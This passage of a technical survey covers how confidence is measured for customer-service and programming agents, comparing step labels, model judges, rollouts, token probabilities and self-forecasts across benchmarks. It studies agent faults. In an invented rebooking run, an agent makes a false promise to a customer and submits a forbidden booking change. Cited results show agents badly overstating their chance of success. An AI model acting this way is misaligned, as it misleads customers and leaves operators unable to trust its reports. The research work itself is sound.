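An agent often has more than one good next move, so high entropy in its choice doesn't mean it is likely to be wrong. If it is equally likely to open the conversation by asking for the user ID, the reservation number, both, or the preferred departure time, and all four are acceptable, its choice has an entropy of 2 bits but no chance of being wrong. An agent split evenly between refusing a forbidden change and submitting it has an entropy of only 1 bit, but it will be wrong half the time.

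The relevant quantity is the probability that the agent picks any acceptable action:

$$P(\text{right}\mid h)=\sum_{a\in \mathcal{G}(h)} \pi(a\mid h)$$

Here $\mathcal{G}(h)$ is the set of acceptable actions after history $h$ and $\pi(a\mid h)$ is the agent's probability of choosing action $a$. This gives 1 for the opening question and 0.5 for the forbidden change. Without knowing $\mathcal{G}(h)$, an evaluator can't distinguish an agent that lacks knowledge from one that has several good options. Oh and colleagues list this as an open problem and add that agent tasks are rarely specified well enough to rule out the alternatives.

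It is harder to tell whether two actions are equivalent than whether two sentences are. Sentences are equivalent if they mean the same thing, but Lin and colleagues point out that the equivalence of actions also depends on their consequences in the task. For example, two cancellation calls may differ by one character and cancel different bookings. *Canonical Procedural Actions* (2026) presents a protocol for annotating what an agent did in retail customer-service conversations from τ³-bench, τ²-bench's successor. The first sample of 32 conversations produced 973 records of actions, about 30 per conversation. The protocol doesn't cover whether an action was right, but a common vocabulary of actions may make it easier to list the acceptable ones.

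Experts also disagree about which strategies are acceptable. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026), three experts independently examined every step of 289 runs of web-research tasks, with no guidance on which strategy to prefer. Of the steps that at least one expert flagged as causing failure, 16.2% were flagged by all three, 27.8% by two, and 56.1% by only one. In one example, an expert expected the agents to search the web first, while another was content for them to start by writing code.

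Some of this disagreement probably comes from carelessness or fatigue, which the percentages can't separate from real differences of opinion. Customer-service policies leave less room for argument than open-ended research does. Still, where experts do differ, forcing a consensus discards information. An evaluator could instead keep the fraction of experts who accepted the step and compare the agent's confidence with that. A confidence of 0.7 would then look reasonable for a step that two of three experts accepted.

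### When the agent repairs its own mistake

If the rebooking agent had reread the record, apologised and refused the change at step 5, the task would have succeeded. Step 4 would still be wrong by its local goal but right under the survival definition, and the probability of eventual success would have dipped and then risen. The agent's confidence of 0.70 at step 4 would have a squared error of 0.49 under local-goal labels and 0.09 under survival labels. Under the rule Fan and colleagues use, the false promise would be labelled −1 and the apology +1, because a correction counts as progress.

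Their data show how poorly the final grade substitutes for step labels. The figures below come from 250 runs on each benchmark.

| Runs | Right steps | Neutral steps | Wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, successful | 89.3% | 2.6% | 8.0% |
| τ²-bench, failed | 47.3% | 4.7% | 48.0% |
| BFCL, successful | 91.8% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| BFCL, failed | 64.3% | 3.9% | 31.9% |

If an evaluator gave every step its run's final grade, and counted neutral steps as acceptable, these labels would differ from the human ones for roughly a third of the steps on τ²-bench and two-fifths on BFCL. Most of the differences would come from good steps in failed runs. The labels would differ more often if only the original mistakes counted as wrong.

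Labels that single out one step can also blame an error that the agents later recovered from. Barke and colleagues describe a run in which Zhang and colleagues had blamed a step that the agents recovered from by switching tools. The run became unrecoverable only later, when an agent invented a file path. The definition of a decisive error partly explains this. If correcting a mistake also means making all the later actions correct, then correcting almost any early mistake will make the run succeed, even if that mistake did no lasting harm.

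### Human annotators

Human labellers must first agree on what a step is, because log formats differ and one entry may contain a message, several tool calls or a whole sub-task. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that converts six log formats into an ordered, nested list of steps, built partly because every research group had been writing its own converter.

Fan and colleagues' labelling procedure is the most relevant, since half of their runs come from τ²-bench and BFCL. Their annotators had a computer-science degree and at least a year's experience with language models, and had to pass a test first. Two annotators labelled each run independently, agreeing on 89.1% of steps, and then settled their differences by discussion. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.767. Chance alone would therefore have produced agreement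 on about 53% of steps, mainly because most steps are right.

The annotators also saw official solutions and draft labels from three language models, which could have swayed them. Fan and colleagues had a separate group relabel 100 runs without the model drafts, and the new labels matched the originals on 84.06% of steps. They conclude that the drafts mostly made the work easier. That seems fair, although the lower figure means the drafts may have had some influence.

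Agreement is weaker when annotators must find the step where a failure began. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators reached a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure similar to κ) of 0.72 when identifying the responsible agent in a team and 0.64 when identifying the step. Annotators in Zhang and colleagues' study were unsure of 15% to 30% of their own labels. Barke and colleagues report a κ of 0.89 on 30 runs, but this appears to measure agreement on the type of failure, not its position.

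Labelling runs by hand is slow. Barke and colleagues needed an average of 20 minutes for each failed τ-bench retail run, which had a median of 36 steps. At that speed, one annotator would need about 93 hours to cover one run of each of τ²-bench's 278 tasks, and two independent annotators would need twice that between them. Labelling every step thoroughly would probably take longer than looking for failures. In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) report that each run on research and programming tasks took 30 to 40 minutes and cost $12.66, and that four rounds of checking brought the total to nearly two hours.

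Even carefully checked labels contain errors. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) re-examined the TRAIL labels and found that annotators placed related errors inconsistently, sometimes on a tool's output and sometimes on the model's message. Some written justifications also contradicted the text the annotator had marked. Misplaced labels matter a great deal for calibration because moving a label by one step pairs it with a different step's confidence.

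### A language model as judge

A language-model judge reads the task, the policy and the run, and labels the steps. It can read the whole run at once or go through it step by step. Zhang and colleagues also tried a binary search, in which the judge repeatedly decides which half of the run contains the error.

Using a model as the judge costs far less than human labelling. Barke and colleagues estimate 5 cents per run with GPT-5, but on τ-bench this judge found the critical step in only 29.9% of failed runs. To improve it, they had a model turn the tool definitions and the policy into explicit checks, such as whether a number the agent quoted matches the tool's output, and gave the judge a list of violations. This raised the accuracy to 42.7% and the cost to 18 cents per run, but the judge's choice was still about five steps off on average.

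Models label individual steps more accurately than they find the first mistake. The best of the 20 models that Fan and colleagues tested as judges, Gemini 3 Flash Preview with extended reasoning, matched the human label on 81.6% of steps but identified the first error, or correctly found none, in 65.8% of runs. The judges tended to call steps right when they weren't, and struggled most with neutral steps. Newer models probably do better.

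In and colleagues argue that benchmarks have also made judges look worse than they are by accepting only one answer. They ran each judge three times, ranked steps by how often it flagged them, and compared that ranking with one based on how many experts had flagged each step. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the longer runs, where 1 is a perfect ranking and guessing scores 0.13. Such a ranking is useful for debugging, but this result doesn't show that a judge's individual labels are accurate enough to score confidence.

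Suppose an agent reports 0.9 confidence on every step and is right 90% of the time, and a judge labels right steps and wrong steps with the same 82% accuracy. The judge will call $0.9\times0.82+0.1\times0.18\approx0.76$ of the steps right, so a perfectly calibrated agent will look overconfident by 14 percentage points. A judge biased towards "right" could hide real overconfidence.

Worse, the judge may make the same mistakes as the agent. If both misread the same policy rule, the judge will approve steps on which the agent was confidently wrong. Bouchard and Chauhan mention a milder form of this risk in τ²-bench, where the model that grades some retail tasks is from the same family as one of their agents and the simulated customer. Huang and colleagues found that two models labelling the same runs agreed 91% of the time, with a κ of 0.82, but two models can agree on a wrong label.

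An evaluator who uses a judge should therefore also have people label a random sample of steps, and use those labels to check the judge's error rate separately for steps where the agent's confidence was high and steps where it was low.

### Comparison with reference actions

If a benchmark includes a correct list of tool calls, a program can mark each of the agent's calls as right when it matches one on the list. τ²-bench similarly checks the finished run for required actions. Once someone has written the list, applying this check to single calls would take almost no extra work.

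When an agent's actions are labelled by comparing them with a reference list, the typical error is to reject a good action because it isn't on the list. For example, an agent can correctly find a reservation through the customer's profile instead of the reservation number. The comparison works better for calls that change the database than for look-ups, because τ-bench's tasks allow only one correct result for the database, while an agent can look things up in many ways.

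It also ignores what the agent tells the customer. In the rebooking task, the correct list contains no database changes, so a program would flag step 7 as an unwanted change. It would miss the false promise at step 4, because that was a message and not a tool call.

*ToolComp* (2025) combines reference actions with human labels. An annotator marks each step of the model's run as correct or incorrect and rewrites any incorrect step before the model continues. This produces both step labels and a valid solution. Every step follows a correct history, so each label measures success at that step without the effect of earlier errors. But the labels can't show whether an agent notices and repairs its own mistakes, because the annotator corrects them first.

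### Continuation rollouts

An evaluator can estimate the probability of eventual success by experiment, whereas people and judges can only guess at it. The evaluator restores the database and the conversation to their state after step $t$ of a recorded run, lets the agent and the simulated customer continue to the end, and grades the result. The estimate is the share of $N$ such continuations, or rollouts, that succeed. Lin and colleagues suggest rollouts for points in a task that too few recorded runs reach.

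The estimate has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{V_t(1-V_t)}{N}}.$$

With a true probability of 0.5 and 20 rollouts, the standard error is about 0.11, so a 95% interval extends about 0.22 on either side of the estimate. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take 100 rollouts. Measuring the effect of one step means subtracting two estimates, which raises the standard error to about 0.16. Twenty rollouts per estimate would probably be enough to detect the drop of 0.43 at step 4 of the rebooking run, but not a drop of 0.1.

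Rollouts can't establish survival labels with certainty either. If all 20 continuations fail, the true chance of success could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. Failed rollouts also can't show that a better agent would have failed. A person who knows that the booking software can't reverse a change can sometimes tell immediately whether the task can still succeed.

Running 20 rollouts from each of 15 checkpoints in each of τ²-bench's 114 retail tasks requires $114\times15\times20=34{,}200$ continuations. τ²-bench estimates that one pass through all its tasks with GPT-4.1 costs about $40. At that price, the continuations would cost about $4,900 if each were as expensive as a full run. Many start near the end of a run, so the actual cost would be lower. A well-funded group could afford this, but each additional agent needs new rollouts because the probability depends on which agent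 continues.

The procedure also requires an environment that the evaluator can reset exactly, such as τ²-bench's simulated database but not a live website. The simulated customer's mistakes affect the estimate as well as the final grade.

### Datasets with step labels

Several datasets from 2025 and 2026 already contain human labels for steps in tool-using runs. The last column gives the best result for a language-model judge in the work that introduced each dataset.

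| Dataset | Size | What people labelled | Reliability of the labels | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentProcessBench, by Fan and colleagues | 1,000 runs, 8,509 steps | Every step as right, neutral or wrong | 89.1% agreement, κ 0.767 | 81.6% of steps, 65.8% of first errors |
| MP-Bench, by In and colleagues | 289 runs | Every step, by three experts | All three agreed on 16.2% of flagged steps | Scored by ranking only |
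| AgentRx, by Barke and colleagues | 170 failed runs | All failures, and the critical one | κ 0.89 on 30 runs | 42.7% of critical steps on τ-bench |
| Who&When, by Zhang and colleagues | 184 failed runs | The decisive error | Annotators unsure of 15–30% | 14.2% of decisive steps |
| TRAIL, by Deshpande and colleagues | 148 runs, 841 errors | Every error, with its type and impact | Reviewers changed 5–6% of log entries | 18% for place and type on research tasks, 5% on programming |

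The reliability figures aren't comparable across benchmarks. In TRAIL, for example, reviewers corrected existing labels, which usually produces fewer disagreements than labelling from scratch.

*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) adds 88 failed runs from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark with 220 tools, and marks the steps that contributed to each failure. Its annotators first removed 12 failures that the agent hadn't caused. This precaution would also suit benchmarks with unreliable simulated customers.

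AgentProcessBench is the best starting point for studying calibration in customer service. It draws 250 runs each from τ²-bench and BFCL, labels every step, and includes successful runs, which are needed to measure how often a confident step is right in general. AgentRx has only 39 τ-bench runs, all of which failed, but its failure types are informative. In a third of those runs, the critical failure was that the agent lacked complete information about what the user wanted, so doubt about the request would have been justified.

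Step labels can make a weak agent look better than it is. Fan and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B, the smallest of their five models, had the lowest success rate but a fairly high share of correct steps, because it tended to give up early on hard tasks and so had fewer chances to go wrong. An evaluator comparing the step-level calibration of two agents should check that their runs are similar in length, or at least compare the first errors separately.

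None of the five datasets in the table is described as including the agent's own confidence. Who&When's annotators recorded only their own certainty. For now, researchers have to add the agent's confidence themselves, for example by replaying each recorded history to the same model and asking how confident it is in the action it took. This is easiest for models with open weights, such as the two Qwen models in AgentProcessBench, because researchers can run the same version again. Confidence obtained afterwards may still differ from what the agent would have reported at the time, since being asked for a number can change what an agent does next.

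## Where an agent's confidence number comes from

An evaluator can get a confidence number for an agent in four ways: read the model's token probabilities, have the agent state a number as it works, ask a model to assess the run, or repeat the task and see how much the runs agree. These methods differ in cost, in the access they need, and in when they produce the number. The timing matters a great deal for an agent that can take actions such as changing a booking.

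| Source | Access needed | Extra cost per task | When the number exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Probabilities of the tokens the agent writes | Almost none | Once the agent has written an action, before the software carries it out |
| Confidence stated at each step | Control of the agent's instructions | A few tokens per step | With each action |
| Self-assessment | The transcript | One model call or more | Usually after the last action |
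| Agreement among runs | An environment that allows reruns | Several complete runs | After every rerun has finished |

### Token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Suppose an action has $L$ tokens and the model gave probability $p_j$ to the $j$-th token it wrote. Bouchard and Chauhan test the sequence probability (SP) and its length-normalised version (LNSP):

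$$\mathrm{SP}=\prod_{j=1}^{L}p_j,\qquad \mathrm{LNSP}=\Bigl(\prod_{j=1}^{L}p_j\Bigr)^{1/L}$$

Long actions get a low SP even when the model had little doubt about any token. With 40 tokens at 0.95 each, SP is only 0.13. LNSP corrects for length and gives 0.95, but it can stay high when the model is unsure about a single token. If the model gives 0.99 to 39 tokens of a cancellation call and 0.5 to the digit that determines which booking to cancel, LNSP is 0.97. That is higher than the first action's 0.95, even though the agent is close to guessing which booking to cancel.

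Entropy also takes account of the tokens the model didn't choose. Bouchard and Chauhan take the five most likely tokens at each position, rescale their probabilities to sum to 1, and compute

$$c_j = 1+\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{5}p_{j,k}\log p_{j,k}}{\log 5},$$

which is 1 if one token has all the probability and 0 if the five are equally likely. They then average $c_j$ over the action.

These numbers measure how predictable the wording was, not how likely the action is to be right. For example, a model can split its probability between opening with "Certainly" and "Of course", then assign very high probability to the words of the false promise that follows.

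Token probabilities can also be hard to get. Oh and colleagues point out that most frontier models don't consistently provide them. Even where a provider does, its built-in tool-calling interface may not include them for the tool call itself. Bouchard and Chauhan therefore had their agents write every tool call as ordinary text. In their check on retail tasks with GPT-4o-mini, the agent succeeded on 36.8% of tasks with text calls and 40.4% with built-in calls, a difference that chance could explain. But most deployed agents use the built-in interface, so their operators may not be able to compute scores that depend on token probabilities.

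### Which tokens to read and how to combine steps

An evaluator can score the whole text of a single answer, but an agent's step may mix reasoning with the action, and the customer's reply follows. Bouchard and Chauhan score only the tokens of the action, which can be a tool call or a message.

An evaluator could also try to measure uncertainty about the customer by computing the probability that the agent's model assigns to the customer's words. Oh and colleagues tried this on τ²-bench and compared the results with the probabilities from the model that played the customer. The two distributions differed markedly, so the agent model's probabilities are a poor guide to how unpredictable the customer was.

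The evaluator then has to turn $T$ step scores $s_1,\dots,s_T$ into one score for the run. The common rules are

$$g_{\text{mean}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}s_i,\qquad g_{\min}=\min_i s_i,\qquad g_{\text{first}}=s_1,\qquad g_{\text{last}}=s_T,$$

along with weighted means that favour early or late steps. (More elaborate methods model how uncertainty propagates from one step to the next.) The choice can reverse a comparison between runs. The next table applies the four rules to the two invented rebooking runs, both of which failed, and to a successful run in which the agent reported 0.85 at every step.

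| Run | Mean | Minimum | First | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed, with a dip at the false promise | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Failed, with doubt only at the last step | 0.87 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Successful, steady throughout | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The minimum ranks both failures below the success, the last step ranks one below it, and the mean and the first step rank both above it. The minimum makes sense if one bad step ruins a task, but a long run has more chances to produce a low value by accident. The last step makes sense if the agent learns as it goes, though by then it may already have made a harmful mistake.

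In a pilot on τ²-bench, Oh and colleagues used the mean. They tested two token-probability scores and stated confidence, with GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 as agents. In the table below, negative log-likelihood is the average of $-\log p_j$, so it carries much the same information as LNSP. The last three columns give the AUROC for predicting task success.

| Agent and domain | Success rate | Negative log-likelihood | Entropy | Stated confidence |
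|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 51% | 0.597 | 0.580 | 0.575 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 52% | 0.624 | 0.611 | 0.685 |
| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 45% | 0.469 | 0.468 | 0.523 |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 97% | 0.645 | 0.664 | 0.580 |

These results are weak, and on retail they are close to what guessing would give. The scores had a statistically significant correlation with the reward only for GPT-4.1 on telecom. Kimi-K2.5 rarely failed on telecom, so its figures there depend on a handful of failures.

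Oh and colleagues also tracked the average uncertainty over each run. It didn't usefully separate failed runs from successful ones, and in telecom it fell more sharply towards the end of failed runs, meaning that failing agents became more certain of their actions. An average over steps can't distinguish an agent that has found the answer from one that has settled on a mistake.

### Confidence stated at each step

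Asking the agent to attach a confidence number to each action works with any model and takes almost no extra compute. The instructions must specify whether the number refers to the current action or the whole task.

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) collected stated confidence and token-probability scores at every step from five open-weight models. The agents searched the web to answer difficult questions from BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Stated confidence at the last step had a mean AUROC of 0.85 (range 0.74 to 0.92) over the 15 combinations of model and benchmark. No other way of combining the stated numbers beat taking the last one. Part of the gap between this result and the τ²-bench pilot is probably because the pilot used the mean, although the tasks and models also differed.

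The numbers were much less useful earlier in a run. Halfway through, no signal had a mean AUROC above 0.60, and at 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70. Using the lowest confidence so far raised the halfway figure only to 0.62, and classifiers that combined five signals did no better than stated confidence alone.

Li, Yu and colleagues attribute this mainly to changes of direction. On BrowseComp, the agent abandoned its line of search at least once in 87% of runs, and did so an average of 8.5 times per run. Before the last such change, confidence was almost uncorrelated with whether the final answer was right. Within five steps after it, the correlation rose to between 0.3 and 0.5. This seems reasonable, because low confidence at step 10 may be a fair judgement of a search that the agent drops at step 11.

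They recommend letting the agent finish and then using its final confidence to decide whether to start again, which worked better in their experiments than intervening partway. That suits research, where a restart takes only time and money, but not customer service, where the agent may already have cancelled someone's flight. However, a customer-service agent may change direction less often than a web-research agent, so its early confidence could be more informative. There is little sign of this in the τ²-bench pilot, but the pilot didn't measure AUROC at different points in the run.

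Run length may also explain part of why step-by-step confidence appears to predict failure. Failed runs are often longer, so a score that just falls with every step can predict failure fairly well. Lin and colleagues tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) distinguishes three reasons why confidence at a given step can rank successful attempts above failed ones. The task may be easy, the attempt may be going well, or the run may be nearly over. Only the second shows that the agent can tell a good attempt from a bad one. To isolate it, Hathidara compares successful and failed attempts at the same task and step number.

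The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on household tasks (ALFWorld), text-adventure games (TextWorld) and simulated shopping (WebShop). Before training, the model's stated confidence in eventual success was almost useless. Hathidara then trained it with a reward that included $1-(c-Y)^2$ at every step, where $c$ is the stated confidence and $Y$ is the final outcome.

| Environment | AUROC before training | AUROC after training | Step number and output length alone | After training, with those two factors removed |
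|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 | 0.626 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 | 0.677 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.811 |

Training helped in all three environments, but a predictor that didn't use the confidence number still did better in two of them. Some signal remained after Hathidara removed the effects of step number and length. In a separate experiment, where the agent learned from its own live runs in ALFWorld, ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 without a drop in the success rate. The agent had mostly learned to predict, from the first step, which tasks it would fail. It was much worse at predicting which of several attempts at the same task would succeed. Recognising hard tasks helps an operator decide which customers to send to staff, but it is less useful for spotting the moment when an ordinary request goes wrong.

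### Predicting success before, during and after a task

Instead of asking for a number at every step, an evaluator can ask for a separate assessment. Bouchard and Chauhan use two versions. In P(True), the model reads the transcript and answers TRUE or FALSE to whether the agent completed the task, and the confidence is the probability of the token TRUE. This requires token probabilities. In the other version, the model answers yes or no and states the probability $q$ that its answer is correct, so the confidence is

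$$c=\begin{cases}q & \text{if it answers yes}\\ 1-q & \text{if it answers no.}\end{cases}$$

The model's input contains the policy, the tool descriptions and everything up to the agent's last action, but not the hidden task instructions or the customer's final reply.

A confidence number can also be collected before an agent finishes its task. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro and asked a second agent, built on the same model, to estimate the chance of success. Before the attempt, the second agent could read the code but not run or change it. During the attempt, it read the partial run at the 25%, 50% and 75% points. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch. In another version, the researchers told it to look for bugs before giving a number.

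| Model | Actual success | Mean forecast before | Mean forecast after | Mean forecast after looking for bugs | Best Brier score | Brier score if always forecasting the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% | 0.26 | 0.20 |

Every model was badly overconfident, and none of the forecasting methods achieved a better Brier score than always predicting the base rate. GPT-5.2-Codex solves about a third of such tasks, and giving every task a one-third chance of success would have scored better than the model's own forecasts.

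Seeing the finished patch didn't help much either. AUROC was slightly higher for estimates made before the attempt than for those made after it in all three models (0.62 against 0.58 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.64 against 0.55 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.53 against 0.51 for Gemini 3 Pro), though with 100 tasks none of these differences is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. In one task involving a browser's dark-mode setting, the forecaster first put the chance of success at 45% because the agent would have to know the exact name of an obscure option. It raised that to 82% after reading the patch, but the patch failed.

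Forecasts made during an attempt usually fell as the work went on. For Claude Opus 4.5, mean confidence fell from 58% at the first checkpoint to 17% at the last. Confidence fell by similar amounts in successful and failed attempts, and the two averages stayed within five points of each other, so the drop is little evidence that the agent recognised trouble. An operator who stopped runs when confidence dropped would have stopped successful runs about as often as failing ones.

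Looking for bugs gave the best calibration, at a little over twice the cost per task. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered the forecasts for good and bad patches by almost the same amount, so it didn't help distinguish them. Kaddour and colleagues got better calibration by applying Platt scaling, which fits a curve from scores to outcomes, to the ordinary review scores. This gave an ECE of 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug search. But the AUROC was only 0.58, so the recalibrated forecasts must mostly be close to 35%, much like a constant forecast. For the other two models, looking for bugs lowered confidence more on failed patches than on successful ones, which would be a real gain if it holds in a larger sample.

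More recent models are probably better calibrated. Rabanser and colleagues tested models up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and found that agents had improved at rating their own confidence after finishing a task. The Claude models did especially well. The tests covered customer service and general-assistant tasks, so they don't show whether agents are still extremely overconfident on programming tasks.

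Rabanser and colleagues also found that wrong answer keys can explain some apparent overconfidence. An earlier audit had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so they used the other 26 for their main results. When they compared the two sets, almost every agent was better calibrated on the verified tasks.

An agent may also stop without giving a final self-assessment. *CodeActionBench* (2026), which tests agents that write code to control a robot, asks the agent to state at the end of a task whether it succeeded. In the three set-ups it compares, every attempt without such a statement had hit a limit on time or tool calls, and four of those attempts had succeeded. Counting a missing statement as a confident failure, or filling in 0.5, would distort the results.

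### Agreement among repeated runs

If an agent handles the same request several times and does something different each time, it probably doesn't know what to do. Agreement methods measure this directly. The evaluator records one run $F$, repeats the task $m$ times with some randomness to get $\tilde F_1,\dots,\tilde F_m$, and averages a similarity:

$$C(F)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathrm{sim}(F,\tilde F_j)$$

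The methods differ in how they define similarity. For action sets, Bouchard and Chauhan use the share of action types that the two runs have in common, where a type is either the name of a tool or "message". For action order, they count the edits needed to turn one sequence of types into the other:

$$\mathrm{sim}_{\text{set}}=\frac{|S_F\cap S_{\tilde F}|}{|S_F\cup S_{\tilde F}|},\qquad \mathrm{sim}_{\text{order}}=1-\frac{\mathrm{edits}(F,\tilde F)}{\max(T_F,T_{\tilde F})}$$

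Suppose the agent repeats the eight-step rebooking run, and this time it asks for the details, looks up the reservation and correctly explains that the ticket can't be changed. The two runs have opposite outcomes, but their measured similarity depends on the method.

| Method | What it compares | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| First action | The type of the opening action | 1.00 |
| Action frequencies | How often each type occurs | 0.84 |
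| Action set | Which types occur at all | 0.50 |
| Action order | The sequence of types | 0.38 |
| Judged equivalence | Whether both runs reach the same outcome | 0.00 |

Both runs start with a message, as most customer-service runs do, so the first action provides almost no information. The missing search and booking change affect the results of the other three action methods to different degrees. None of them uses the arguments of a tool call, so two runs that cancel different reservations would count as identical.

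Judged equivalence avoids this by having another language model read both transcripts and decide whether they end with the same result for the customer. On pairs of airline and retail runs where the database shows whether the results match, the judge found 93% of the equivalent pairs and was right about 88% of the pairs it called equivalent. A sixth method compares only the closing messages, using a small model that estimates whether two texts contradict each other. This most closely resembles how researchers compare repeated answers to a single question, but an agent's closing message may describe a change the agent never made.

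Agreement between runs can be misleading because an agent can repeat the same mistake. On τ²-bench, the judge rated 95% of pairs equivalent when both runs succeeded, 22% when only one did, and 40% when both failed. GPT-4o-mini succeeded on only 11% of telecom tasks, so most pairs there were two failures. As a result, judged equivalence had an AUROC of 0.34, below the 0.5 expected by chance, which means higher agreement was a sign of failure.

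Rerunning the task is also expensive. Bouchard and Chauhan used three reruns, which roughly quadruples the cost of a task, although the judge adds only about $0.002. More reruns would probably help, since the mean AUROC for judged equivalence on τ²-bench rose from 0.63 with one rerun to 0.68 with three. With a real customer, the main obstacle is that nobody would go through the same conversation four times, so an operator would need a simulated customer and a copy of the database.

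A version that uses less compute keeps the conversation so far and samples only the agent's next action several times. None of the sampled actions are carried out, so this gives a confidence number before the agent acts. Bouchard and Chauhan tried it with GPT-4o-mini on the airline tasks, and the best AUROC was 0.59. They scored it against the final reward, so the test doesn't show whether it would be better at detecting a wrong step.

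### Five models on four datasets

Bouchard and Chauhan's study is the most direct comparison of these families on τ²-bench and BFCL. They tested GPT-4o-mini, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3 on the three τ²-bench domains and BFCL's multi-turn tasks, for a total of 20 combinations, or cells. They used each score to predict whether the agent's main run, made without random sampling, would pass. Most of these models are small or old, so the results may not carry over to the strongest current agents.

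Token probabilities did best on BFCL, where the mean or minimum of the entropy score reached an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.71 for three of the models, but they were erratic elsewhere. The main comparison has 240 results, covering three scores (SP, LNSP and entropy) and four ways of combining steps in each of 20 cells. AUROC was below 0.5 in 91 of these results, meaning higher confidence went with failure. Many of those could be due to chance, but in 21 the whole 95% interval was below 0.5, and 15 of the 21 were on telecom.

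For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom, the mean of SP over the run had an AUROC of 0.725, the best token-probability result on any τ²-bench domain. Taking SP from the first step instead gave 0.228. An evaluator also can't settle on one good rule for each model, because a rule that works on one domain can fail on another. With GPT-4o-mini, the minimum of LNSP had an AUROC of 0.72 on retail and 0.24 on telecom. A score whose AUROC is reliably below 0.5 is informative in principle, because an evaluator could reverse it, but finding out whether to reverse it requires graded runs from the same model and domain.

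Self-assessment was steadier and needs only one more model call. P(True) scored between 0.75 and 0.85 on BFCL for all five models. On the airline tasks it ranged from 0.23 to 0.66, and the version in which the model states a probability ranged from 0.40 to 0.70. A model's success rate did not predict how well its self-assessment worked. Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3 both passed 74% of airline tasks, but P(True) scored 0.36 for one and 0.66 for the other.

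Calibration varied just as much. The ECE of the self-assessments ranged from 0.05, for GPT-4o-mini on telecom, to 0.56, which two models reached for opposite reasons. Qwen2.5-7B passed only 16% of retail tasks. Always reporting a confidence of 0 would have given it an ECE of only 0.16, so its ECE of 0.56 must come mostly from overconfidence. MiniMax-M3, using P(True), had the same ECE on airline but passed 74% of those tasks. Always reporting a confidence of 1 would have given it an ECE of 0.26, so it must have given low confidence to many successful runs. A general correction for overconfidence would make its calibration worse.

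Measures of agreement among runs were often the strongest family. Judged equivalence reached 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B on airline, and agreement on action sets reached 0.85 for MiniMax-M3 on telecom. The study also gives an average for each family, but those averages need careful interpretation.

| Family | Methods to choose from | Extra runs | Mean AUROC of the best method in each cell |
|---|---|---|---|
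| Token probabilities | 12 | 0 | 0.628 |
| Self-assessment | 2 | 0 | 0.691 |
| Agreement on actions | 4 | 3 | 0.705 |
| Agreement on closing message | 1 | 3 | 0.603 |
| Judged equivalence | 1 | 3 | 0.686 |

The average uses whichever method in the family scored best in each cell, but a real operator would have to choose beforehand. Families with more methods also have more chances to score well by luck, so the lead of action agreement (the best of four methods) over judged equivalence (one method) could easily be an artefact. Choosing the best option separately for each cell makes a large difference for token probabilities. On τ²-bench, it gives a mean AUROC of 0.62, while the best single option used throughout gives 0.53.

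Bouchard and Chauhan also report how well the number of agent steps predicts failure. On the airline tasks, its AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.78, and for three of the five models it beat every uncertainty score in the main comparison. These comparisons are rough because they use only 50 tasks, but anyone proposing a confidence signal for a whole run should first show that it predicts failure better than the step count does.

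### An estimator trained on whole runs

If no single score or combining rule works everywhere, one option is to compute many scores and learn from graded runs which ones matter. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) does this with a method called Holistic Trajectory Calibration. Despite its name, the method produces a confidence number rather than a measure of calibration, so an evaluator still needs ECE or the Brier score to judge its output.

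The method turns the token probabilities of a finished run into 48 features. Some describe how confidence changes from step to step, and others how much it fluctuates within a step. A third group covers the first and last steps, and a fourth covers the run's overall shape, such as the number of steps. Logistic regression then combines the features $\mathbf{x}$ into one confidence:

$$C=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{x}+b)}}$$

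The weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$ come from runs with known outcomes. Zhang, Xiong and Wu chose a simple model because graded runs are scarce. Trained on 100 to 400 runs, it had lower and more stable errors than neural networks. A reduced version, which drops features that don't help, generally did best. The next table compares it with the agent's stated confidence on short factual questions (SimpleQA), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and Humanity's Last Exam.

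| Dataset | ECE, stated | ECE, trained | AUROC, stated | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
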